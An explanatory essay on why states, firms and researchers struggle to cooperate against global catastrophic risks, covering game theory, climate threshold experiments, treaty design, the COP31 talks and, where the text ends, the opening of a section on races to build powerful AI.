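# Obstacles to cooperation among states, firms and researchers on global catastrophic risk

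## What joint action on catastrophic risk requires

Global catastrophic risks could kill a large share of humanity or wreck civilisation worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, the impact of a large asteroid, and the misuse or failure of new technologies. Nearly all governments, companies and scientists would like to avoid such events, and they know roughly what would help prevent several of them. Yet their cooperation has been uneven. Smallpox is gone and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but greenhouse gases are still accumulating. Scholars developed much of the theory about such failures before these dangers arose, using meadows, trade unions and farm tariffs as their examples.

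Definitions of a global catastrophe differ in how much harm they require. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) define a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today. The US Congress's 2022 definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no numerical threshold. Existential risk is a narrower term. The US statute limits it to human extinction, while Rhodes and Kemp also include any drastic and permanent curtailment of society's progress.

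Joint action means that several parties each do something, or refrain from something, that reduces a shared danger only if enough of them take part. Vaccination campaigns and test bans are examples. States, firms and researchers attempt it under different rules. A national government can tax people to pay for an army or a road, but as the research group AI Impacts (2016) points out, nobody can impose laws on countries in the same way. Rhodes and Kemp, who mapped the treaties hazard by hazard, found that even where international law covers a danger, as with nuclear weapons and climate change, the institutions often lack clear means of enforcement.

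Unlike states, firms have governments above them, and a government could order every firm in an industry to take the same precaution at the same time. If firms try to arrange this among themselves, they risk breaching competition law, because an agreement among rivals to hold back can look very much like a cartel. Researchers answer to employers and funders as well as to the law. Career incentives are the main obstacle to cooperation among them, because jobs and prizes tend to go to whoever publishes first and seldom to those who are cautious.

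### Why a common interest is not enough

*The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's 1739–40 account of why large groups struggle to act jointly. Hume argued that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

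Social scientists long assumed that a group with a common interest would act on it, much as a single person would. The economist Mancur Olson attacked that assumption in his 1965 book, *The Logic of Collective Action*. His short restatement, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), uses the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. The tariff would raise the price for every grower, including free riders, who benefit without paying towards the lobbying. One farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes, so a self-interested farmer keeps the money. If all the farmers reason this way, there is no lobby and no tariff. A group has a collective-action problem when each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than they could be.

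A hypothetical example shows why members of larger groups have less reason to act. Suppose a precaution costs whoever takes it $1 and brings the group $10 in benefits, shared equally. In a group of two, each member's share is $5, so the precaution is worth taking even if the other member does nothing. In a group of ten, the share is $1, which only covers the cost. In a group of 200, about the number of states in the world, the share is $0.05, so nobody acts, even though each precaution would bring the group ten times its cost.

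Olson thought groups could solve this problem in two ways. If a group is small enough, its members notice one another's behaviour and can bargain. A large group needs selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributed. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and farm organisations have deducted dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurers pay to farmers. Governments use compulsory taxes for the same purpose. The member that most wants the collective good may also supply some of it alone, and the others, who receive the same amount, then have no reason to add anything. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small, and he saw it in military alliances.

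Olson's argument is more encouraging for some catastrophic risks than for others. A handful of states hold the large nuclear arsenals, and a handful of firms train the most capable AI models, so bargaining within each group is at least possible. But a group of firms small enough to agree on a precaution would also be small enough to agree to overcharge customers. Olson's own example of a small group that cooperates is a pair of large firms, and one of the things they cooperate on is a higher price. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that when people of the same trade meet, "the conversation ends in a conspiracy against the public".

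The number of parties also does not by itself determine whether joint action succeeds. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* considers the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. The treaty had many parties, so by Olson's reasoning it should have struggled. However, substitutes for the chemicals were available, the danger of skin cancer was easy to explain, and by the calculations of the time most countries stood to gain more than they would spend. Some influential states had reason to act even alone. Group size matters because it reduces each member's stake, so a large group can still act if its members' stakes remain large.

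### Two games that look alike from outside

Suppose two parties, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or to defect by going ahead with something dangerous. Each cell in the tables below lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher formalised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
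| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by restraint and 1 by defecting. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so A would defect even if it trusted B completely. B reasons in the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Scott Barrett (1999) concludes that when the parties play only once, the lack of a central authority is fatal to the collective good. This can happen even when nobody is foolish or ill-informed. In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, Barrett (2016) identifies circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe that it is in their collective interest to avoid.

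The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B restrains itself | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best by matching B's choice. If *p* is the probability that B chooses restraint, then restraint is worth 4*p* to A and defection is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Both are worth 2 when *p* is one half. Above that, A does better with restraint. Below it, A defects, even though it prefers joint restraint to any other outcome. If each side expects the other to defect, both will defect.

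In a stag hunt, promises alone are not enough to secure cooperation. A party that has already decided to defect gets a payoff of 3 if the other side restrains itself and 1 if it does not, so it too has reason to promise restraint. Because honest and dishonest parties would make the same promise, the promise is weak evidence of what either will do. It has to be backed by something such as a past record, an inspection, or a first step requiring a sacrifice that no cheat would make.

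Whether parties face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem depends on whether each would rather go ahead alone or have both sides hold back. Governments that care mainly about relative gains (what they gain compared with a rival) may prefer being the only one armed to joint restraint, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Earth stewardship*, if every nation preferred to do its part on climate change once a majority had committed to theirs, the dilemma would become a coordination problem with several stable outcomes, some better for everyone than others.

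### Meeting again

The parties in these tables meet only once, but real ones usually meet again, and repetition is the standard way out of a prisoner's dilemma. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an essay on international relations theory, describes a school, neoliberal institutionalism, that bases its hopes for cooperation on repeated interaction. A state that cheats can expect retaliation later, perhaps in another area, such as higher tariffs for breaking an arms agreement.

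Suppose A and B play the dilemma above repeatedly, each restraining itself until the other defects and then defecting for good. Let *d* be the probability, after any round, that another round follows. Steady restraint has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting brings 4 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more. This threshold is low, but it assumes that the victim notices the defection at once. If the defection stays hidden for one more round, the defector gets 4 in both rounds, and *d* must be at least about 0.58.

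The parties must be able to see what the others do. Rhodes and Kemp compare two treaties that differ widely in this respect. The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and an inspection regime, while the ban on biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no verification system. The parties must also expect to keep dealing with each other. When both know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first.

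It is also harder to punish only the free rider when there are many parties. In a two-party exchange, one side can refuse to continue if the other tries to free ride. Members of a large group who stop contributing in order to punish a free rider damage their own interests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes a weaker threat in environmental treaties, where members cut pollution more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which hurts them as well as the country that left.

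Catastrophic risk makes it harder to sustain cooperation through repeated interaction. If one party defects and causes an irreversible disaster, the others have no later round in which to retaliate. In a race, gaining the lead once may be worth more to a party than all the future cooperation it gives up. Repetition works best for the small, frequent steps that come before a disaster, such as reports, inspections and annual cuts.

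### Adding up the efforts

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good, a benefit that those who did not contribute cannot be excluded from, often depends on the smallest or largest contribution. Economists had assumed that it was the sum of all contributions. If three countries put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the world gets 16 when the total counts, 2 under a weakest-link rule, which counts only the smallest contribution, and 9 under a best-shot rule, which counts only the largest.

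Incentives to contribute depend on the rule. The country contributing 2 to a weakest-link good cannot free ride on the others, because any cut it makes lowers the result by the full amount for everyone, itself included. Under a best-shot rule, everyone except the leading contributor can stop contributing and lose nothing. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play such games, moving in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding would be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best-shot. They also noted that people generally free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. This is somewhat encouraging, though laboratory players do not have to answer to voters or shareholders.

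The benefit of cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on the total cut by all countries. A tonne cut in one country helps as much as a tonne cut in any other, but each country bears the full cost of its own cuts and most of the benefit goes abroad. The need for cooperation is clearest for public goods of this kind, which also need enforcement. The incentives can change, however, if there is a threshold of emissions beyond which catastrophe becomes likely.

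Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, because any country that still had smallpox could reinfect its neighbours. A 1960 World Health Organization conference therefore urged countries to synchronise their campaigns. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, Brazil and many African states declined to start vaccinating, and it took dedicated funding from 1967 to persuade governments to take part. Cooperation required every country to meet a minimum standard, with help for those that could not reach it alone. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) puts the global benefits at more than 400 times the cost and argues that, in theory, neither the national programmes nor the aid should have suffered from free riding. Yet the money was hard to raise, which Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, drawing on Barrett's work, attributes partly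 to free riding among rich donors. Unlike eradication itself, the fund depended on the total contributed, so one donor's money could replace another's.

Deflecting an asteroid needs the least cooperation, because one capable country can protect everybody and has enough to lose to make the effort worthwhile even if nobody else pays. Rhodes and Kemp found that governance in this area is minimal, that technical experts at national space agencies and research institutions do most of the work, and that detection and prevention seem to function well. But if several countries could deflect the asteroid, each may wait for the others to pay. Other countries may also object to the method. The Arms Control Association's *Planetary Defense* warns that using nuclear explosives against an asteroid would severely challenge long-standing legal restrictions on such devices.

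Halts and bans fit this scheme awkwardly. Barrett, in a table that AI Impacts reproduces, puts them in a separate class called mutual restraint, with the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on testing as examples. They need no shared funding but are difficult to enforce. A halt resembles a weakest-link good, and must include everyone, if one lapse is enough to cause disaster. If each lapse adds a little to the danger, the halt resembles a good that depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, and a partial halt still helps. A single problem can also fall into several classes. For superintelligent AI, AI Impacts classes the technical work of making it safe as best effort, and the agreement not to seize its benefits for one country as mutual restraint.

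### Finding the obstacle by its remedy

*The Free Rider Problem* sorts remedies by whether they change the actions open to the parties, the outcomes of those actions, or what the parties want. The same categories can be used to diagnose why negotiations failed. Negotiations that fail for quite different reasons can look identical to an observer, who can tell them apart by asking which change would have produced agreement.

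One way to identify what prevents two sides from cooperating is to ask whether both would sign a contract that some authority would enforce against either of them. If both would sign, but would not restrain themselves without the contract, they have a commitment problem. This is the case in the prisoner's dilemma above, where both prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, and a certain penalty of more than 1 for defecting would lead both to cooperate. If one side would refuse to sign, it expects more from open rivalry than from joint restraint on the terms offered, and only a different payoff will change its decision, such as compensation, a cheaper substitute or a larger share of the gains. If both would cooperate without the contract once they had reliable information about each other's conduct, they have an information problem, as in the stag hunt.

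Some obstacles would remain even with all of this in place. Personal conflict is hostility or distrust between particular people that would persist even if their material interests changed. Removing it requires replacing someone in the negotiations. Reputational concern is reluctance to act or speak because of what others would think. Overcoming it requires a private meeting, a secret ballot, or the discovery that colleagues hold the same view.

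The method has limits. Nobody can rerun a negotiation with one thing changed, so the evidence has to come from approximations, such as what happened after a director resigned or an inspector arrived. Obstacles also accumulate, and removing one may only expose the next. Even when a remedy is available, parties may not use it. In an experiment by Barrett, groups could choose between a prisoner's dilemma and a tipping game, in which contributing benefits a player once enough others contribute. Groups that chose the tipping game did significantly better, yet many kept choosing the dilemma, apparently because its highest possible payoff was larger. Finally, a refusal doesn't always mean there is an obstacle, since a party may judge, perhaps correctly, that a halt would do more harm than good.

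In an invented case, two laboratories, Aldine and Corvo, are developing the same technology, which staff at both believe could cause a catastrophe. Their directors meet to discuss a six-month halt but do not agree to one. Corvo's director tells her colleagues that she does not trust Aldine, a remark that would fit almost any of the diagnoses.

Suppose that Corvo has the stag-hunt payoffs and puts the chance that Aldine will really stop at 40 per cent. Stopping is then worth 1.6 to Corvo, and carrying on 1.8. If inspectors raised Corvo's estimate to 60 per cent, stopping would be worth 2.4 and carrying on 2.2, so Corvo would stop. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, inspection alone would not change Corvo's choice, since at 60 per cent stopping is worth 1.8 and carrying on 2.8. Corvo would also need something like a licence that either laboratory forfeits if it resumes early. Or perhaps Corvo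 has money for only four months and would refuse even a binding halt, in which case a bridging grant might change its answer.

The obstacle may equally be the relationship between the two directors, and it probably is if their deputies could agree on the same terms in an afternoon. Or Corvo's director might be willing to sign in private but fear that her investors would take a halt as an admission that she had fallen behind. In that case, a public request from a regulator to both laboratories at once would help her more than any inspection of Aldine.

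## Free riding and uncertain danger points in climate policy

In the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, governments agreed to prevent dangerous climate change but did not specify how much warming was dangerous. They named a limit of 2°C in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added an effort to stay within 1.5°C. If every country feared the consequences of exceeding such a limit, that fear might itself discourage free riding. The economist Scott Barrett has worked out the conditions under which it would.

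### Barrett's threshold argument

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, distinguishes gradual climate change, which gets slightly worse with each tonne emitted, from a catastrophe that happens only if emissions pass a danger threshold. Limiting gradual change is a prisoner's dilemma. His argument about catastrophe runs as follows:

1. If countries know where the threshold is, each one's effort can be decisive. When the others have cut just enough between them, a country that falls short pushes everybody over the line, itself included.
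2. If the catastrophe would cost a country more than it saves by falling short, it will do its share as long as it expects the others to do theirs. The countries therefore have a coordination problem, which they can solve by talking and signing a treaty.
3. Uncertainty about the damage makes little difference, because countries can act on the average loss they expect.
4. Uncertainty about the threshold's location makes a great difference. A country that cuts slightly less raises the chance of disaster slightly. It shares that extra risk with everyone and keeps the whole saving, so free riding pays again.

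Climate thresholds are very uncertain. One widely cited estimate puts the threshold for losing the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Barrett concludes that fear of such a threshold strengthens the case for cooperation without making cooperation more likely.

An example from his model shows how severe a catastrophe must be for countries to cooperate to avoid it, even when they know the threshold. Twenty countries must cut emissions by 600 units in total, or 30 units each. Each unit cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country because it slows gradual warming. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, so a fair share costs 450. Acting alone, a country would cut 1 unit at a cost of 0.5. By dropping from 30 to 1, it saves 449.5 and loses 29 from faster warming, a net gain of 420.5. It will therefore cut its share only if the catastrophe would do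 it at least 420.5 in damage. But the 20 countries together benefit from avoiding the catastrophe once the damage to each reaches 50. If the damage to each is between 50 and 420.5, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How large the loss must be

Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied the problem with a laboratory game in 2008. Each player in a group of six received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without discussing it with the others. If the fund reached €120, all the players kept whatever money they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it, depending on the version of the game. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the design, the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change when a group succeeded.

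A player who pays the fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps the other €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player either keeps all €40 or loses everything, depending on luck.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Player keeps if all pay €20 | Player expects if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

When the risk of loss is 90 per cent, paying a fair share is worthwhile if the others pay theirs, because it turns an expected €4 into a certain €20. When the risk is 10 per cent, meeting the target leaves even the group as a whole worse off, because its six members keep €120 in total, compared with an expected €216 if they paid nothing. Missing the target at that level of risk is therefore not a failure to cooperate. At 50 per cent, the two outcomes are worth the same on average, so only a dislike of risk favours paying.

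Most groups missed the target. When the risk of loss was 90 per cent, and success was clearly worth having, five groups out of ten reached it. This seems to count against Barrett's claim that countries can coordinate around a known danger, but he attributes the failures to the ban on communication. He also works out what a treaty would do in the same game. Suppose all six players agree to pay €20 each, and that if one withdraws, the other five will pay exactly €84 between them. A player who left could then pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and keep €4 on average. Either is worse than the €20 the player would keep by staying, so nobody leaves. The weak point is that the five must convince the sixth that they would stop at €84, even though this would put their own savings at risk.

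### Talking, and unequal wealth

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested the effect of communication in a game played by 240 students in groups of six, with the same €120 target and a 50 per cent chance of loss. A computer made the decisions in the first three rounds, taking €6 from every player in half the groups. In the other groups it took €12 from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving the poor with €28 and the rich with €40. This inequality represented a world in which some countries had grown rich by emitting. In some groups, players could also make non-binding pledges, twice during the game, about how much they intended to give.

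| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 groups reached the target | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Pledges helped most where wealth was unequal. Each version had only ten groups, so the evidence is weak. If pledges had no effect, a rise from two successes to six or more would still occur by chance about one time in twelve. The players' behaviour fits the result, though. If everyone shared the remaining cost equally, a poor player would end with €14, the same as the expected payoff from paying nothing and taking the gamble. The poor therefore gained from success only if the rich paid more. In successful groups the rich did, giving €3.17 on average in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players and 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should have contributed more.

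Communication seems to work by encouraging people who already want to contribute. A later game experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, found that messages helped cooperative players persevere after their group had fallen behind but had no effect on genuine free riders.

### Uncertain damage and an uncertain threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment that tested the claims about uncertainty with 400 students in groups of ten. Players bought poker chips, which stood for emission cuts. Each player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they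 would each buy.

In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips. Other versions randomised the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both. Players had to buy their chips before a computerised spinning wheel set the random values.

| Version | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Both known | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Loss uncertain | 10 of 10 | 156 |
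| Threshold uncertain | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When players knew the threshold, a fair share of 15 chips cost €6. A player who bought none would save that €6 but lose €15 when the group fell short, plus the €0.75 that the chips would have paid back. When players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip paid back another €0.05, so it wasn't worth €1 to the buyer, even though it was worth €2 to the ten players together. If everyone bought only the cheap chips, the group had 100, which was certain to be too few, so even those chips gave no protection.

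Players also kept their pledges less reliably when they did not know the threshold. When they knew it, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they did not, they proposed larger group totals, about 166 chips on average, and each group pledged about 158 but bought only 77. Many said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals to get others to contribute. In the groups that knew the threshold, players could trust each other's pledges because everyone knew that everyone else had a selfish reason to keep them.

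*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment with 500 students on how precisely a threshold must be known for groups to cooperate to avoid it. With a loss of €15, a chip bought in a range *w* chips wide is worth €15/*w* to its buyer in reduced risk, and it costs €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. The two are equal when *w* is about 15.8, so a chip is worth more to its buyer than it costs only if the range is narrower than that. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups in ten made certain of avoiding the loss and the other six gave themselves at least a 30 per cent chance. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss. Cooperation therefore broke down somewhere between a width of 10 chips and a width of 20, which fits the calculation.

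Climate scientists look for early warning signals, such as a system recovering ever more slowly from small disturbances, that might narrow the range of possible thresholds in time to avoid crossing one. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave groups such a signal halfway through a ten-round game. Cooperation did not improve when the warning narrowed the threshold's range to within 30 per cent of its expected value. A warning accurate to within 10 per cent raised contributions, but not reliably enough to prevent disaster.

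An uncertain threshold does not always destroy cooperation. In a later experiment with 750 people, Hurlstone, White and Newell (*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*) found no significant difference in contributions between groups facing a known threshold of 100 tokens and groups facing one anywhere from 50 to 150. Uncertainty did reduce contributions when the average threshold was 150 tokens, three quarters of what the players had. Under uncertainty, groups in both versions contributed about as much as full cooperation required, and more than self-interest would predict. The harm from uncertainty may therefore depend on how much it costs to avoid the danger. Climate policy requires large cuts, so uncertainty may still reduce cooperation there, but the results suggest that cheaper clean technology could help cooperation as well as reduce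 costs.

### What students can show about states

Experimenters can change one rule and keep the others fixed, which historians of treaties cannot do. When contributions halve after the threshold becomes uncertain, but do not change after the damage becomes uncertain, the incentive itself is the likely cause. The games are also evidence against the idea that collective action fails only because people misunderstand the danger. Barrett and Dannenberg's players answered questions about the rules and evidently understood them, but still let the disaster happen.

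The success rates themselves should not be applied to diplomacy. States have alliances and reputations to protect, unlike students playing anonymously for an afternoon, so the experiments may understate how much governments will cooperate. They may also overstate it, because a student who free rides may lose €15 within the hour, whereas a minister may be out of office before the damage arrives. Barrett's model treats perhaps a century of decisions as one. *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (Maggi and Staiger, 2022) includes the harm that one generation passes on to later ones, who have no seat at the negotiations.

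Tavoni and colleagues themselves advise caution, because real countries face unequal losses and have no known, fixed target sum. Players in most of the games also know the odds for each possible threshold. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier studies treated uncertainty as a known probability distribution, which climate scientists cannot supply with any confidence. Each country in these games is also usually represented by one person, who faces no pressure from domestic interests such as a coal industry.

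### Treaties that must enforce themselves

If fear of a threshold is not enough, countries need a treaty that makes restraint worthwhile for each of them. Barrett calls such a treaty self-enforcing. No member gains by leaving it, no outsider gains by joining, and the members do not want to change its terms once they know who has joined.

Barrett's 20-country model shows why demanding treaties stay small. If warming is gradual and there is no catastrophe, each unit of emissions cut is worth 1 to every country. It is therefore worth 3 in total to three countries that sign a treaty, and they agree to cut 3 units each. Four signatories would cut 4 each, and so on. If one member leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit, and the others cut less because each cut now benefits fewer members.

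| Members | Each member cuts | A member that leaves saves | It loses through the smaller total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 20 | 20 | 199.5 | 38 |

In the model, a country gains nothing by leaving a treaty with three members, but it gains by leaving one with four and gains far more by leaving one with 20. The only useful treaty that survives therefore has three members. It raises the world's total emissions cut from 20 units to 26, compared with 400 under full cooperation. The limit of three depends on the model's assumptions about costs. Larger treaties can survive under other assumptions, but in the cases Barrett cites, they do so only where full cooperation would achieve little more than countries achieve alone. Negotiators can usually attract more members by asking less of each.

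The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 faced this free-riding problem. It set binding emission limits only for industrialised countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada, far from meeting its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. A country that missed its target was supposed to make a deeper cut in the following period, but it could avoid this penalty by refusing a target for that period or by leaving the protocol. Barrett blames Kyoto's failure mainly on this lack of enforcement.

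The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had advantages that Kyoto lacked, including available substitutes for the chemicals it controlled. It also restricted trade in those chemicals, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. Suppose that joining costs a country 4 more than it gains from its own cuts, and that each member's refusal to trade with it costs it 0.1. With ten members, an outsider loses 1 in trade and stays out, but with more than 40 it loses more than 4 and does better to join. Beyond that point, each new member gives the remaining outsiders a stronger reason to join. The restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, and countries could read them in the treaty, whereas the location of a climate threshold is uncertain.

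Barrett and Dannenberg recommend looking for similar devices for the climate and also point to technical standards. MARPOL, the treaty that limited oil releases from tankers, used a standard that became more valuable to each country as others adopted it. Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that climate change is harder. The chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol went into a limited range of products, whereas almost everything in world trade takes energy to make. Broad trade restrictions would therefore cost the countries imposing them a great deal, and the threat has to be one that members would carry out.

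### Are domestic losers the real obstacle?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that this line of research focuses on the wrong problem. They found little evidence that governments hold back because they fear others will free ride. Governments adopt climate policies, or fail to, largely regardless of what other countries do and whether a treaty is in force. In their view, a better explanation is conflict within each country between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose. Coal regions, oil companies and heavy industry stand to lose a lot and fight hard, while the many people who would benefit are seldom organised. If they are right, even a perfectly enforced treaty would not remove the main obstacle to climate policy.

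The objection is right about who blocks climate policy. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy publication, also describes the costs of climate action as heavily concentrated among fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy.

But governments can free ride without responding to one another's policies, so their lack of response is poor evidence against free riding. In Barrett's model of gradual warming, a country acting alone cuts 1 unit whether the others cut nothing or 20 units each, because its own benefit from a unit never changes. Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge that the two theories often predict the same behaviour, so the record of who adopted which policy cannot by itself show which theory is right.

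Free riding can block emissions cuts even when no domestic group stands to lose from them. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, of which $10 would fall on the country making the cut. Even with no coal lobby, a government that cared only about its own citizens would refuse to spend $50 to save them $10. If a strong lobby led the same government to reject a measure costing only $5 a tonne, the obstacle would be domestic politics, because the measure would save the country more than it cost even without a treaty.

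Both obstacles can affect the same government, but they have different remedies. Trade penalties or payments from abroad can make the $50 cut worthwhile. For the $5 measure, the government needs to compensate the miners or defeat them politically. Foreign trade penalties can also affect domestic politics, because they give the exporters they would hurt a reason to lobby for the cuts.

### Paris and the record to 2026

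The Paris Agreement abandoned binding national targets. Each country sets its own target, reports on its progress and is supposed to offer more every five years. Almost every state joined, as expected when members choose their own obligations. The designers hoped that public comparison would push countries to do more. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes another chip game, in which Barrett and a colleague tested that mechanism. When players reviewed one another, groups set higher targets and individuals pledged more, but they contributed barely more than they did without review.

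The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that countries' pledges would lead to 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century if carried out in full, and that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C. Countries have therefore pledged less than the agreed limit requires, and are doing less than they pledged. Students facing an uncertain threshold behaved similarly, but governments giving in to domestic lobbies would leave the same gaps.

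The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 Framework Convention. These reversals followed changes of president, which supports Aklin and Mildenberger's argument that domestic conflict shapes climate policy more than concern about free riding does. No other country followed the United States out in 2020, as they would also expect. Still, leaving is easy partly because the agreement requires only a year's notice and imposes no fine or trade penalty.

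The parties to the convention met at COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. The talks ran almost two days over and ended without the general political declaration, or cover decision, that the hosts had proposed. The final draft accepted that warming would exceed 1.5°C and called for limiting the excess, but it did not mention fossil fuels. It also promoted carbon capture, which opponents feared would excuse continued fossil fuel production. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected the draft, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

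The result was not as bad as reports of a collapse suggest. Mynet's *Antalya'da düzenlenen COP31 sona erdi* points out that most past COPs also ended without a cover decision, although such decisions had become usual since 2021. The conference presidency counted 36 agenda items on which countries agreed, including rules for carbon markets and a work programme on climate finance. A cover decision would not have obliged anyone to cut emissions. The failure to adopt a decision on the work programme for cutting emissions was a more direct setback. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) cites the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi think tank, as saying that Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft.

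Free riding does not explain those objections very well. A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, but a major oil exporter loses customers when other countries burn less oil, so it may oppose their cuts as well as its own. Such a country might refuse even a treaty with flawless enforcement. To change its position, it would need compensation, new sources of income, or the prospect of losing more by staying out than by joining.

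The European Union refused for a different reason. It said it was holding out for stronger action, and it preferred no declaration to one that it thought weakened earlier promises. But sources in the host presidency told Hürriyet Daily News (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*) that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, and that the Union then raised objections over trade provisions.

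Money was scarce even where countries agreed on its purpose. A year earlier, they had promised to triple finance for adapting to climate change by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on a baseline for measuring the increase. Pledges to the Adaptation Fund came to about $50 million, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029.

Outside the formal negotiations, about 80 countries backed a voluntary pledge to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use to 35 per cent by 2035. The pledge is closer to the kind of standard Barrett and Dannenberg favour, because electric vehicles and heating become cheaper and easier to use as more countries adopt them. However, the countries that most need a reason to join are those that depend on income from the fuels electricity would replace, and a voluntary pledge does not give them one.

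## Racing to be first with a dangerous technology

A race is a rivalry in which the prize goes to whoever is first or ahead, so competitors lose position by being cautious. A competitor who refuses to hold back wants a lead or fears that a rival will take one, and a lead is valuable only because the others do not have it.

Free riders and racers both benefit when a rival takes precautions. A free rider gains from the added protection, while a racer gains because the precautions slow the rival down, as any other delay would. A subsidy for safety work may therefore win over a free rider, but a racer may turn down even fully subsidized work if it takes time. To end a race, the parties have to reduce the prize for winning, share it, or find a way for each to rely on the others not to pull ahead.

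Most recent theory about such races concerns artificial intelligence, although much of the reasoning applies to any dangerous technology that rewards speed.

### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
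2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.
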